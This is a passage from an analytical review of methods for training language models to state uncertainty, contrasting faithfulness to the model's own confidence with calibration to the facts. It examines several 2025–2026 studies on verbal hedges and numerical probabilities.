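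No people read the rewritten answers. The three models that scored the lexicon also measured the calibration of the results, so an expression that all three misread would still look well calibrated. Their scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected, but the prompt for the three models included examples from the same project's human ratings. A correlation with average ratings also doesn't show whether the models disagree as much as people do, and Belem and colleagues' results suggest that the models disagree less. In the example above, the concentration is 20 because the model sampled 20 answers. It doesn't represent readers, and step 3 matches it with a lexicon value that measures something else.

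Yeh and colleagues also propose a new measure, *Faithfulness Divergence*, for which lower values are supposed to be better. It multiplies the concentration by how far the Beta distribution would have to shift after one observation of whether the answer was right. They intend it as a diagnostic and state that it isn't a proper scoring rule. The following values, for answers that are right 90% of the time, show why nobody should train on it.

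| Average reading of the phrase | Concentration | Average Faithfulness Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 20 | 0.29 |

The measure gives a better score to a phrase that readers disagree about than to a clear one with the same mean, and a better score to "75%" than to the correct "90%". RALC's reported gains on it, of up to 66%, are therefore weaker evidence than the reductions in calibration error. The correction in step 2 fits the mean to right and wrong answers using logarithmic loss, a proper scoring rule, instead of this measure.

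### Faithful to the model or to the facts

Elsewhere in this literature, *faithful* usually means that the wording matches the writer's own confidence, which researchers estimate from how often the writer's sampled answers agree. Suppose a writer gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, and such answers are right 60% of the time. Stating 90% confidence would be faithful, but the calibrated figure is 60%.

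| The writer says | Faithfulness (1 minus the gap to its own confidence) | Average log score of a reader who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" | 1.0 | −0.98 |
| "60%" | 0.7 | −0.67 |

Under Band and colleagues' reward, a model scores higher for saying "60%". The faithful statement describes the model, and a developer who knows the model's track record could convert it into a 60% forecast, but an ordinary reader doesn't know that track record.

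Training for faithfulness has the practical advantage that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers to each question and, for each answer, measure the share of the other nine that are compatible with it. They convert that share into a hedge using a table based on research into how people use hedging words: "possible" from 40% to 55%, "likely" up to 70%, "quite likely" up to 80%, "very likely" up to 90% and "certain" above that. They then fine-tune the model on its own answers with these hedges added.

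A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the wording has no relation to the model's confidence. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when told to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. After training, the share of responses that contained the correct answer fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

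Like summary distillation, the method starts from sampled answers, but it hedges one at a time without listing the others. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, for example, the trained model wrote that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did, which gave the user a name that is probably wrong and no better candidate. At the bottom of the table, an answer supported by fewer than a tenth of the other samples is labeled "impossible", even though the model has just given it. A reader who believed that would assign zero probability to an answer that is sometimes right.

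*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* separates the number from the words. In the first stage, GRPO trains the model to put a numerical confidence on each sentence that matches the agreement between its samples. The reward also includes smaller terms for correct answers and for calibration to the facts. "Metacognitive" refers to an extra prediction: the model estimates what share of its own confidences are faithful. If F is the true share and F′ the estimate, the training computes

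Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

and multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z for responses that were already more faithful than average. A faithful response therefore counts up to twice as much when the model also predicted its faithfulness correctly. In the second stage, another language model replaces the numbers with hedges that suit a given audience and style.

Llama 3.1 8B's average faithfulness on ten sets of questions rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the extra prediction, measured on a revised version of the same scale. It was still 0.82 after words replaced the numbers. Qwen3 8B scored 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning, slightly worse than with no training, and 0.83 with the full method.

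With Llama, the metacognitive step made the model's words match its underlying confidence more closely, but left that confidence less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The researchers report a Brier score that compares the model's confidence with whether it was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved this score from 0.33 to 0.20, but with the metacognitive step it was 0.26. For Qwen, both the match and the score improved. In a human evaluation, raters preferred the new hedges to those from Eikema and colleagues' method about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, but they didn't report what the hedges led them to believe.

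### Numbers or phrases

Models, like readers, create ambiguity, because they use the same phrase for different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average confidence behind each phrase for 13 models on 11 datasets, again using agreement between samples. They tested whether a model uses a word like "perhaps" consistently, not whether it uses the word as people do.

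Within one dataset, a model's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence on new questions to within 8 to 16 points. Across datasets, the error was 12 to 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "likely" about trivia would often misjudge its confidence on another subject. The order of phrases from weak to strong seemed fairly stable for most models, but much of that stability came from counting unhedged sentences as a phrase. Without them, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

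Plain percentages avoid much of this trouble. Readers who adopt a stated percentage as their own belief all end up with the same probability, so the variance term in the Brier formula disappears. The percentage can still be wrong, and sceptical readers can still discount it.

Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people find verbal hedges more intuitive than numerical probabilities, which even experts often misinterpret. Their own experiment tested only verbal hedges, so it doesn't show which form leads to better judgments. A sentence can also use both forms. Microsoft's guidance for product designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, lists "I am 60% confident that…" among its examples and advises testing such wording on the system's actual users because it can backfire.

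A numerical probability seems a better training target than a hedging phrase, and a separate step can translate it into words for readers who prefer them. A developer could then refit the translation to a new audience using a few thousand human ratings, without repeating the reinforcement learning. The developer would still need to test what that audience believes after reading, since ratings of style or tone don't measure this.
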